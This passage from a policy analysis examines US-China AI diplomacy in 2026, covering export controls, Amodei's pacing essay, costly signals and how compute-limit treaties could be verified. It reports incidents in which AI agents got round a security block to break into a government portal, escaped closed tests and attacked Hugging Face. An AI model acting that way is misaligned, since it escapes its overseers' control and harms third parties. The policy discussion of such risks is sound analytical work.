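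An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The administration has not published the framework, and the Center for American Progress describes the result as a de facto secret licensing system. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions kept the models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so for a time American companies faced stricter limits in the United States than their Chinese rivals did.

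These measures cost American companies money, so they are more than talk, but they are weak evidence of a fear of losing control of AI. Blocking foreign access makes sense if the worry is that criminals or rival states will use a powerful model. It does little to protect against a model that nobody can control, because such a model would be just as dangerous on an American server.

American officials' statements about the talks with China support the same conclusion. TechCentral (2026) reported that when Bessent spoke in May of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, he also called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China and did not want to stifle innovation. Before the September talks, American officials suggested that AI companies in both countries might "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

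More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. IFP breaks the letter's reasoning into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would bring serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good response. The letter gives little specific support for any of them.

IFP found the most evidence for the first claim. The length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved on the starting result by 97 percent in about a week, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. The other two claims rest more on argument than measurement, but IFP could not rule them out and thought that was reason enough to prepare.

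The letter is good evidence that people who build frontier AI are afraid, since a slowdown could cost their employers a great deal. It is much weaker evidence that the government they were addressing is afraid. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a similar gap between experts and government. The three travelled to China two weeks before the May summit to make "the American case" about loss of control, and came home convinced that there was a basis for dialogue. But they went as private experts, at a time when their government was talking mainly about terrorists and hackers.

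### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gathering health data broke into an Australian government portal after finding a way round a security block. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and attacked targets including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar but smaller incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

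China's models have the same weakness. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a British test environment, which undercuts the idea, common in Chinese state media, that rogue AI is an American problem. Yet Hugging Face said it had investigated the July attack with an open-weight Chinese model because the more tightly restricted American ones were less useful. The attack that gave Washington a reason to worry about its own companies therefore also gave Beijing an argument against restricting open models.

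If the incidents changed minds, official positions should look different before and after July.

| | Before the July attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US aims for talks | Keep strong models from non-state actors (May) | The same in August; uncontrollable agents added as a possible topic in September |
| US view of slowing down | Keep the lead and avoid stifling innovation (May) | "We can't pause" (Bessent, 8 September) |
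| US rules | Unpublished framework and limits on release (June) | A joint commitment signed by Trump and six AI companies (29 September) |
| Chinese guidance | Loss of control included since 2024 | More on agents and self-improvement (September) |
| Chinese rules | Guidelines for agents (May) | Faster work on a broader AI law (August) |

The clearest change is in what American officials were willing to discuss. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the September summit that future talks could cover responses to "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". The two governments also agreed on an incident channel, which suggests that terrorists were not their only concern. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these discussions with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.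 The incidents seem to have put loss of control on the agenda without making either government more willing to slow down.

Any effect is harder to see in China, where regulators had named the danger two years earlier and issued their guidelines for agents before the July attack. The incidents gave state media vivid material, however. 中国网's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the text of a state television programme, retells the OpenAI break-ins and adds a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a merchant ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. The programme compares AI with nuclear weapons and quotes Hinton's argument that no country wants AI to take over. It presents the danger as shared, though nearly all its examples are American.

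### Regime survival as a motive

The Center for American Progress argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to worry about a rogue AI, because the Communist Party's main interest is to stay in power and nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank also suspects that Chinese leaders believe they can control their own developers, and that they see the greatest danger as an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. On this account, Beijing would want to know how Washington plans to prevent that, and the two governments could have a serious conversation without trust or goodwill.

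The argument fits the Party's known priorities, including the state security minister's decision to put political security first. It also explains why an authoritarian government might take the danger seriously even if it cared little about the rest of humanity. But the think tank cites no Chinese source for the belief that American developers are the main threat, and calls that belief only likely.

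Even if Beijing does believe that the danger lies in American laboratories, that belief supports a joint regime less than it first appears to. Beijing would want those laboratories to slow down, and would accept limits on its own companies only in exchange. It would come closer to wanting joint limits if it doubted its control over Chinese developers. It has some reason to, given Kimi K3's behaviour and the nearly 1,000 large language models that Bloomberg Intelligence counts in China.

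The Chinese Communist Party's wish to stay in power can also give it reason to resist limits on AI, because it relies on economic growth and surveillance, and AI helps with both. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials are anxious that someone could turn Mythos against their country, and that they question why Anthropic denies China access to it. A government worried about a rival's weapon might seek a limit on it, but might equally try to build its own.

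### Safety as a pretext

Each side suspects that the other talks about safety to get something else. Many Chinese commentators see American talk of AI safety as a tool of containment. In *中国AI威胁论*, 谢 (2026), a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, accepts that military AI is dangerous but asks whether Americans judge risk by how a technology is used or by who owns it. 谢 argues that if whoever catches up fastest counts as the threat, safety becomes a reason to hold China back. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers believe that the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is overwhelming. They would not expect a wider American lead to bring a fair offer.

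On 30 August 2026, shortly before the talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published two conditions for a substantive discussion. The two governments must first agree which issues are real security threats and which are merely technological competition. The United States must also prove that any rules bind its own companies. Yuyuan Tantian asked why Washington should want China to restrict models and disclose risks before Washington had investigated companies like Anthropic, published their rules and subjected them to outside audits. The account often signals official thinking, but the Chinese government could disown a post more easily than a ministry's statement.

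The first condition would be hard to meet, though it sounds reasonable. A model that helps terrorists make a virus is a security threat and one that writes better advertisements is competition, but automated AI research is both, because it might produce systems nobody can control and would also strengthen whichever country had it. Both sides must agree on where security ends and competition begins, so Beijing could reject any limit it disliked by saying it concerned competition. The Center for American Progress nevertheless recommends starting with a narrow joint definition, and points out that the post also raised the possibility of joint testing of seriously harmful abilities.

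It considers the second condition mostly met already. The administration has restricted American releases, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models. That assessment is generous to Washington, because the post asked for published rules and outside audits, while the federal framework is secret and the Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028.

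Americans suspect the opposite, that China brings up safety to obtain technology. McGuire holds this view, and China's complaints in Geneva about chip controls lend it some support. Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any deal that trades "chips for safety" but does not reject talks. Such a deal would also make China's motives harder to judge, because China might adopt safeguards only to get the chips.

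China's guidance on loss of control and its guidelines for agents are better evidence on this point, since Beijing issued them without getting any chips in return. They suggest that at least some regulators are sincere, though other parts of the government may still be bargaining and might be just as sincere about wanting export controls lifted. China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website on relations between the two countries, published an argument that suspicion would persist even if both sides worried about losing control, because AI makes intentions hard to verify.

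### What would count as a costly signal

A government that makes no sacrifices may still fear AI, and may race because it is sure that its rival will. Bessent's full remark was "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", which presents China's behaviour as the obstacle and leaves open whether a pause would otherwise be wise. But an official who saw no danger could say the same thing. Only a costly signal, in Kydd's sense, would distinguish a government that fears AI from one that does not.

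| Possible step | Cost to the country taking it | Would an unworried government do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement on human control | Almost none | Yes |
| Publish research on controlling AI | Small | Quite possibly |
| Brief the other side fully on an escape | Embarrassment and some secrets | Probably not |
| Keep a leading Chinese model's weights private | Users and influence abroad | Perhaps, to make money or protect secrets |
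| Limit the use of unreleased models in AI research | Speed in the race | Very unlikely |

The Center for American Progress recommends the first three, though for reasons other than signalling. It argues that publishing control research could be worthwhile even if the other country published nothing, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. Publication is therefore a good idea, but it is weak evidence that a government fears losing control. A frank briefing would be stronger evidence. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that honestly showing China what American developers have observed would be a powerful way to influence it, and calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far.

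Beijing would give up a lot by restricting open-weight models, which are central to China's appeal abroad. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. But Chinese companies may already be withholding their best models for commercial reasons, so outsiders would need to know why a model stayed private. A public finding that it had failed a control test would make it much clearer that Beijing feared losing control of AI.

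Limits on unreleased models would be the clearest sign that either government fears losing control of AI. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so they would not have been stopped by a restriction on sales to foreigners or by a rule like China's, which requires registration before a public launch. Suppose a government ordered a developer to stop using its strongest internal models for research until they passed a test of whether people could control them. The order would slow the country in the AI race without making the models harder for rivals or terrorists to get, so fear of losing control would be the most plausible reason for it.

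## How the fear of losing shapes each government's policy

Neither government has ordered its developers to slow frontier research, and the fear of losing largely explains why. American officials worry about losing their lead, while Chinese officials worry about depending on supplies that the United States can cut off. Because of that worry, Chinese officials have delayed purchases of American chips that would have helped China catch up.

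### Washington wants to win and to sell

The Trump administration named its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. On 13 September 2026, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Five days earlier, Bessent had said the United States could not pause because China would not.

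Bessent's and Trump's remarks imply different games. Bessent described something like a stag hunt, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same, but he was sure China would not. Good evidence of Chinese restraint could therefore, in principle, change his answer. If Trump meant his remark literally, the game is close to what game theorists call deadlock, because a tie is worth nothing to him and better inspections would not make it attractive.

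Trump's remark also assumes that AI is a single race with a finish line. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks share this assumption and expect whoever first reaches something like human-level AI to gain a strategic advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that one country could have the best model while the other had AI in more factories, and that a lead can vanish with the next release. If so, a country would gain less from being ahead than Trump thinks, and would give up less by holding back. But automated AI research could make a lead last, and a cap would most need to limit that research.

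The administration has pursued winning less consistently than its slogans suggest. In January 2026 it lifted the ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and set a 25 percent export tax on any sales, The Washington Times reported. In May the Commerce Department cleared Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to ten leading Chinese technology firms, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. A government that feared losing above all else would be unlikely to allow these sales. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of auctioning access to the highest bidder. In *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, Jenkins (2026), the State Department's top arms control official under Biden, sees a basic contradiction between the administration's talk of winning and its willingness to sell.

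Defenders of chip sales to China usually argue that the sales help the United States win, because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep needing them and Huawei will have fewer customers. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes an earlier decision to license a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to this reasoning. It argues that the strategy is unlikely to work because Beijing is determined to stop depending on American technology.

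Politics turned against selling AI chips to China in November, after a scandal over former Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) writes that opposition to these sales is one of the few positions that unite Democrats and Republicans, and suspects that lawmakers are mainly protecting America's economic dominance. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) want lawmakers to take the opportunity to close the loopholes that China exploits.

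Several bills are ready, and Dario Amodei backs three of them, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Broadly, the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. In early December, Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that Washington was choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, and that a middle path was more likely than either.

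As long as US export controls are mostly executive decisions, a president can offer to relax them in return for Chinese limits on AI. If Congress wrote them into law, the president would need its consent to make that offer. People who think the controls should never be bargained away would welcome this, but it would make it harder to offer Beijing one of the few things it openly wants.

### Beijing wants to depend on nobody

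In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. Chinese officials have called the controls containment, which is close to one American account of their purpose.

Beijing has supported its chipmakers through a national investment fund since 2014, and a third round in 2024 added 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion. This effort predates the American controls, but Rhodium Group judges that they "turbocharged" it. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and mobilise the whole country's resources to do so.

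China's response to offers of American chips shows how seriously it takes the risk of losing. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of its H20 chip, the Chinese cyberspace regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia denied that they did. In the spring of 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, testified that no sales of another Nvidia chip, the H200, had been completed and that Chinese policy was an obstacle.

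Turning away American chips slows AI development in China, whose main chip designer produces less than 4 percent of what Nvidia does. The refusal makes sense if Beijing expects a long contest and fears a sudden cut-off more than a year or two of slower progress, but much less sense if Chinese leaders think the race will be over by 2028. Beijing may instead have refused because it was holding out for better chips, or because Chinese firms can still rent American ones abroad or smuggle them in.

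The open-weight strategy also suits a country short of chips. A company that publishes its model's weights doesn't have to run the model on its own hardware for every customer, as a company selling access does. Customers can use their own hardware, so Chinese models can spread around the world without a worldwide network of Chinese data centres. It is also harder for Washington to keep foreigners from using a model they have already downloaded. An agreement that restricted the release of weights would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose leading companies mostly sell access.

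Chinese officials and advisers also read the history of arms control differently from Americans. Mark Beall, one of the three Americans who travelled to Beijing before the May summit, recounts an exchange with a Chinese counterpart in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Beall remarked that the superpowers had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. Americans who offer the Cold War treaties as a model may not realise that some of their Chinese listeners see those treaties as steps towards the Soviet collapse.

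### The dispute over copied models

In the second week of September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, including Claude and GPT. The alleged method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". It pointed out that many AI companies use distillation, and American companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Americans object to developers distilling other companies' models without permission, which the leading companies' terms of use forbid.

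Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the scale. American companies hold the best evidence in their account records, but they have a commercial reason to complain. Goldstein and Salib noted at the time that OpenAI disclosed no evidence when it made a similar claim about DeepSeek in early 2025. Three government agencies are more credible than one company, though they serve one of the competitors.

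If the accusation is true, an American slowdown would also slow the developers copying American models. But copying would complicate any treaty that limits compute. Imitation usually takes less compute than discovery, so a developer could stay under a cap on training runs and still gain abilities it could not have reached alone with the same chips. Negotiators would have to decide whether distilling a rival's model counted as a violation.

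### Amodei's appeal to slow down and hold China back

On 12 September, days after the agencies' accusation and less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that asked for both Chinese cooperation and tighter controls on China. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

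In January, Dario Amodei had considered a slowdown impossible because autocracies would keep developing AI even if democracies slowed down (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). He now proposed three steps toward one. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China.

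In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he called for a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. He expected such measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes this prediction with disapproval.

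In a passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead and dominate them militarily. If the lead is eight months and the safety work needs an extra 12 to 24, the missing four to 16 months must come from either a longer lead or Chinese restraint. The gap would be smaller if a slower American frontier also slowed China. Tighter chip controls are one way to lengthen the lead, and they would serve Amodei's purpose even if they made Beijing no more willing to negotiate. A Chinese reader could therefore fairly conclude that cooperation was Amodei's second choice.

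Chinese replies to Amodei's essay came within two days. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal post as though it were White House policy. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same newspaper, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei had contradicted himself by admitting that pacing AI development required China's participation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

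Trump was no more receptive, giving his "whoever wins AI, wins" answer the day after the essay appeared. Other Americans attacked Amodei for opposite reasons. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, while *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. He found support mainly in his own industry. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that Saturday night. Huang, then still at Nvidia, had come out against a slowdown two days before the essay.

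In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) praised the new incident channel with China and again recommended coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls". He still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

### Whether pressure brings a deal closer

McGuire's maximum-pressure plan rests on the idea that a weaker China would bargain more seriously. Anthropic made a milder claim in its *2028* paper, predicting that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that when two countries are neck and neck, nothing restrains either of them. The argument has some force, because a country that leads by a year can test a model for another month and stay ahead, while a country that leads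 by a week would lose its lead.

Export controls can also be defended as a way to make American restraint safer, rather than as a way to frighten Beijing. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's compute, and that a research lead of a few months matters much less. As AI improves, compute increasingly replaces labour, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. The United States could then slow its research without losing its main advantage, provided that the export controls hold. But Beijing would see this as restraint by a country that had already made sure it could not lose.

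Goldstein and Salib argued in 2025 that near-parity makes cooperation rational. They suggested a joint AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, with control and profits split equally between the two governments. If both governments were confident that this laboratory had the best models, they would need to watch each other's weaker projects less closely. Restricting China's chips would have the opposite effect, they argued, because a sudden leap by one side could tempt the other to attack first. Bauschard also fears such an attack, and thinks an overwhelming American lead could make China believe it was running out of time to act.

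Pressure may also confirm Beijing's existing suspicions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Chinese leaders is what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants their help with safety while restricting their access to the best chips.

Combining pressure with bargaining has some historical support. NATO put new missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of arms control talks, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate that whole class of missile. A more recent case suggests that pressure can also provoke retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets and electronics. After Trump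 and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its measure for a year.

In both cases, the side applying pressure was willing to lift it in exchange for something. McGuire and Amodei do not propose trading the chip controls for limits on AI, and Carnegie has rejected such a trade outright. A permanent restriction can still weaken China and might persuade Chinese leaders that they are losing. But signing an agreement would not lift the restriction, so any reward for signing would have to come from elsewhere, such as limits on American AI.

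Goldstein and Salib have since moved towards conditional pressure. In October 2026 they wrote that Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual deal, because they expect China to refuse permanent second place. China could avoid the penalty by accepting limits that also bound the United States. This seems to be the best answer to Xiang's charge of contradiction, since a government can pressure a rival and negotiate with it if the rival knows what would end the pressure. The Center for American Progress likewise argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest but not trust.

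The talks so far do not clearly support either theory. At Geneva in 2024, while strict controls were in force, China complained about chips. In May 2026 it agreed to a new dialogue at about the time Washington was approving H200 sales, but Anthropic's Mythos had also just alarmed both governments. In September, less than two weeks after the copying accusation and the quarrel over Amodei's essay, Xi came to Washington and agreed to an incident channel. The two governments have kept talking despite the pressure, but neither pressure nor chip sales has yet led them to limit anything.

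### Who profits from each position

Companies have money at stake on every side of this argument.

| Companies | What they favour | How it could pay them | What complicates the cynical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pacing, with tighter chip controls on China | Weaker competition from cheap Chinese models | It refuses Chinese-owned customers and has delayed its next model |
| Nvidia | Selling chips to China, and no slowdown | More customers, and more demand from the ones it has | Sales might really keep China dependent |
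| Chinese open-weight developers | Freedom to publish weights | Users abroad, with little computing of their own | Some already withhold their best models |
| Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers | Self-reliance | A home market without their strongest competitor | They cannot yet meet demand |

Chinese critics focused on Anthropic's interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and more valuable, once people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

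Chhabra (2025), who led the American team at Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that the company was the only frontier developer to refuse customers majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. The refusal costs Anthropic revenue but also makes copying harder. Outsiders cannot separate the company's motives, so the arguments for and against chip controls have to be judged without reference to them.

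Karpf also criticizes Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without that backing would do little to meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand for proof that American rules bind American companies.

### How much to read into public statements

Trump dismissed a slowdown seven weeks before the midterm elections and ten days before Xi's arrival. Whatever he believed, he had little reason to tell voters that the country should slow down, or to give Xi a concession before the bargaining began. Guo had the same incentives when he answered Amodei. What officials say also depends on their audience. Bessent stressed the importance of the American lead at an event run by Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, but before the May summit he had named runaway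 AI as one of two dangers the presidents should discuss.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) read the Foreign Ministry's reply as a rejection of slowing down. But Singer thinks the rejection probably reflects the state of relations with Washington and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the published sentence, Guo condemns fearmongering and confrontation but does not address whether China would ever slow down, which is consistent with Singer's view.

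Public positions can also make a government look more willing than it is. Stalin endorsed international inspection in 1946 while rushing to build a bomb, and the United States backed away from its own inspection demands in 1987 once Moscow seemed ready to accept them. Historians learned much of this from records that the governments kept secret for decades. The secret records on AI might show that either government is more or less flexible than its public position suggests.

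Leaders' public statements can also limit what they can do later. A president who has told voters that the winner of the AI race wins everything would have trouble presenting a tie as a success. Leaders do sometimes reverse course, though. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with its leader in December 1987.

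## Whether cheating on AI limits could be detected in time

Leaders who wanted a deal would still need to know whether the other side was keeping it. With today's tools, an inspector could probably find any data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but could not reliably tell what its chips were doing. An agreement to switch chips off would therefore be easier to verify than one that allowed some uses and banned others.

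### What an inspector could check

Most proposals for monitoring AI are based on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. It relies on the large number of chips that frontier training uses for long periods, which give inspectors something to check. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors could then re-run random parts of the logged training and see whether they got the same weights.

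*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, extends the idea to a whole agreement. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared chips were doing what their owners said, and that nobody was using undeclared chips. A cheat could exploit whichever check was weaker, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if nobody could find the hidden ones.

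| What to check | What it would catch | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and sales records | New chips that go missing | Companies have records, but no international body audits them |
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres | Yes |
| Security features inside chips | Forbidden work on known chips | Limited versions, which a capable state could probably defeat |
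| Taps and sensors attached to chips | Work that does not match the declaration | Some parts, but no complete system |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Mostly on paper |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Violations that many people know about | Governments could start at once |

Chips are the easiest thing to track because few companies can make them. According to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei. They could record each new chip's serial number and later ask owners to produce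 a random sample. If a fraction f of the chips has gone missing, a sample of n will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1 percent are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including one, though it would not show where the missing chips had gone.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and a site with hundreds of thousands uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can photograph the substations and transmission lines and measure the waste heat. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because some sites are hard to spot from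 above and a photograph does not show what the chips inside are doing.

The hardest thing to check is whether chips are doing only the work that was declared. One approach relies on security features built into the chips, which would sign a record of each job. Nvidia and others already offer such features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic. But Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's versions, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion. The other approach uses separate devices to read the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Inspectors would compare the readings with what the declared work should produce. If the readings were accurate only to within 5 percent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for undeclared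 work.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 30 people, that chance would be 26 percent. Real employees' decisions would not be independent, since a government would choose loyal employees and watch them. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet no defector exposed it for 17 years.

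### A draft agreement in numbers

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a complete treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They draw on Baker and colleagues, and on a 2025 Oxford report led by Ben Harack, for the claim that inspectors could monitor AI chips in practice. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, though Scher and colleagues call their proposed limits best guesses.

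| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The proposed limit is deliberately low, partly because better algorithms keep making models of a given size more capable. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit.

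The proposal would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalent chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen chips would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, but the proposal's own timetable gives the authorities two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips.

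An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would track chips, monitor their use and keep the list of approved training methods. In an emergency, the body's director could change the limits for 30 days, after which the Council would have to agree to keep the change.

A government that suspected a violation would first ask the other government for an explanation, which would be due within five days. The Council could then order a challenge inspection of the suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A proven violation would first lead to extra monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, a government with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, and the other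 members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

A serious flaw in the inspection clause is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory, because the Council decides by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Under the draft, a government whose request for an inspection failed would have only its own intelligence to rely on, and might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking alone.

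Withdrawal would require 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the ABM and INF treaties. During that year, the departing country would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to leave seems very unlikely to do this voluntarily.

### How large a hidden project would be

A single H100 would need 11,691 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, under the draft's assumptions about chip speed. This figure can be used to calculate how many chips a secret training run would need. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think the authorities could find the cluster for a four-month run.

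| Operations | Chips for a four-month run | Chips for a one-year run | Power for the four-month run (chips only) | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 100 | About 30 | 0.07 MW | Could be quite difficult |
| 10²⁵ | About 1,000 | About 320 | 0.7 MW | Unclear |
| 10²⁶ | About 10,000 | About 3,200 | 7 MW | Probably feasible |
| 10²⁷ | About 100,000 | About 32,000 | 70 MW | Easy |

The largest known training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025. A secret run of that size would need roughly 3,000 to 10,000 chips, plus more for experiments beforehand and for running the finished model. Detection becomes uncertain near the lower end of that range.

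Chip records would have to be very accurate to expose such a project. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so 10,000 would be half a percent of its chips. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is 130 times that number. The United States has about seven times as many chips as China, so Chinese inspectors would be looking for fewer than one chip in a thousand. American companies disclose more about their data centres, which would partly make up for this.

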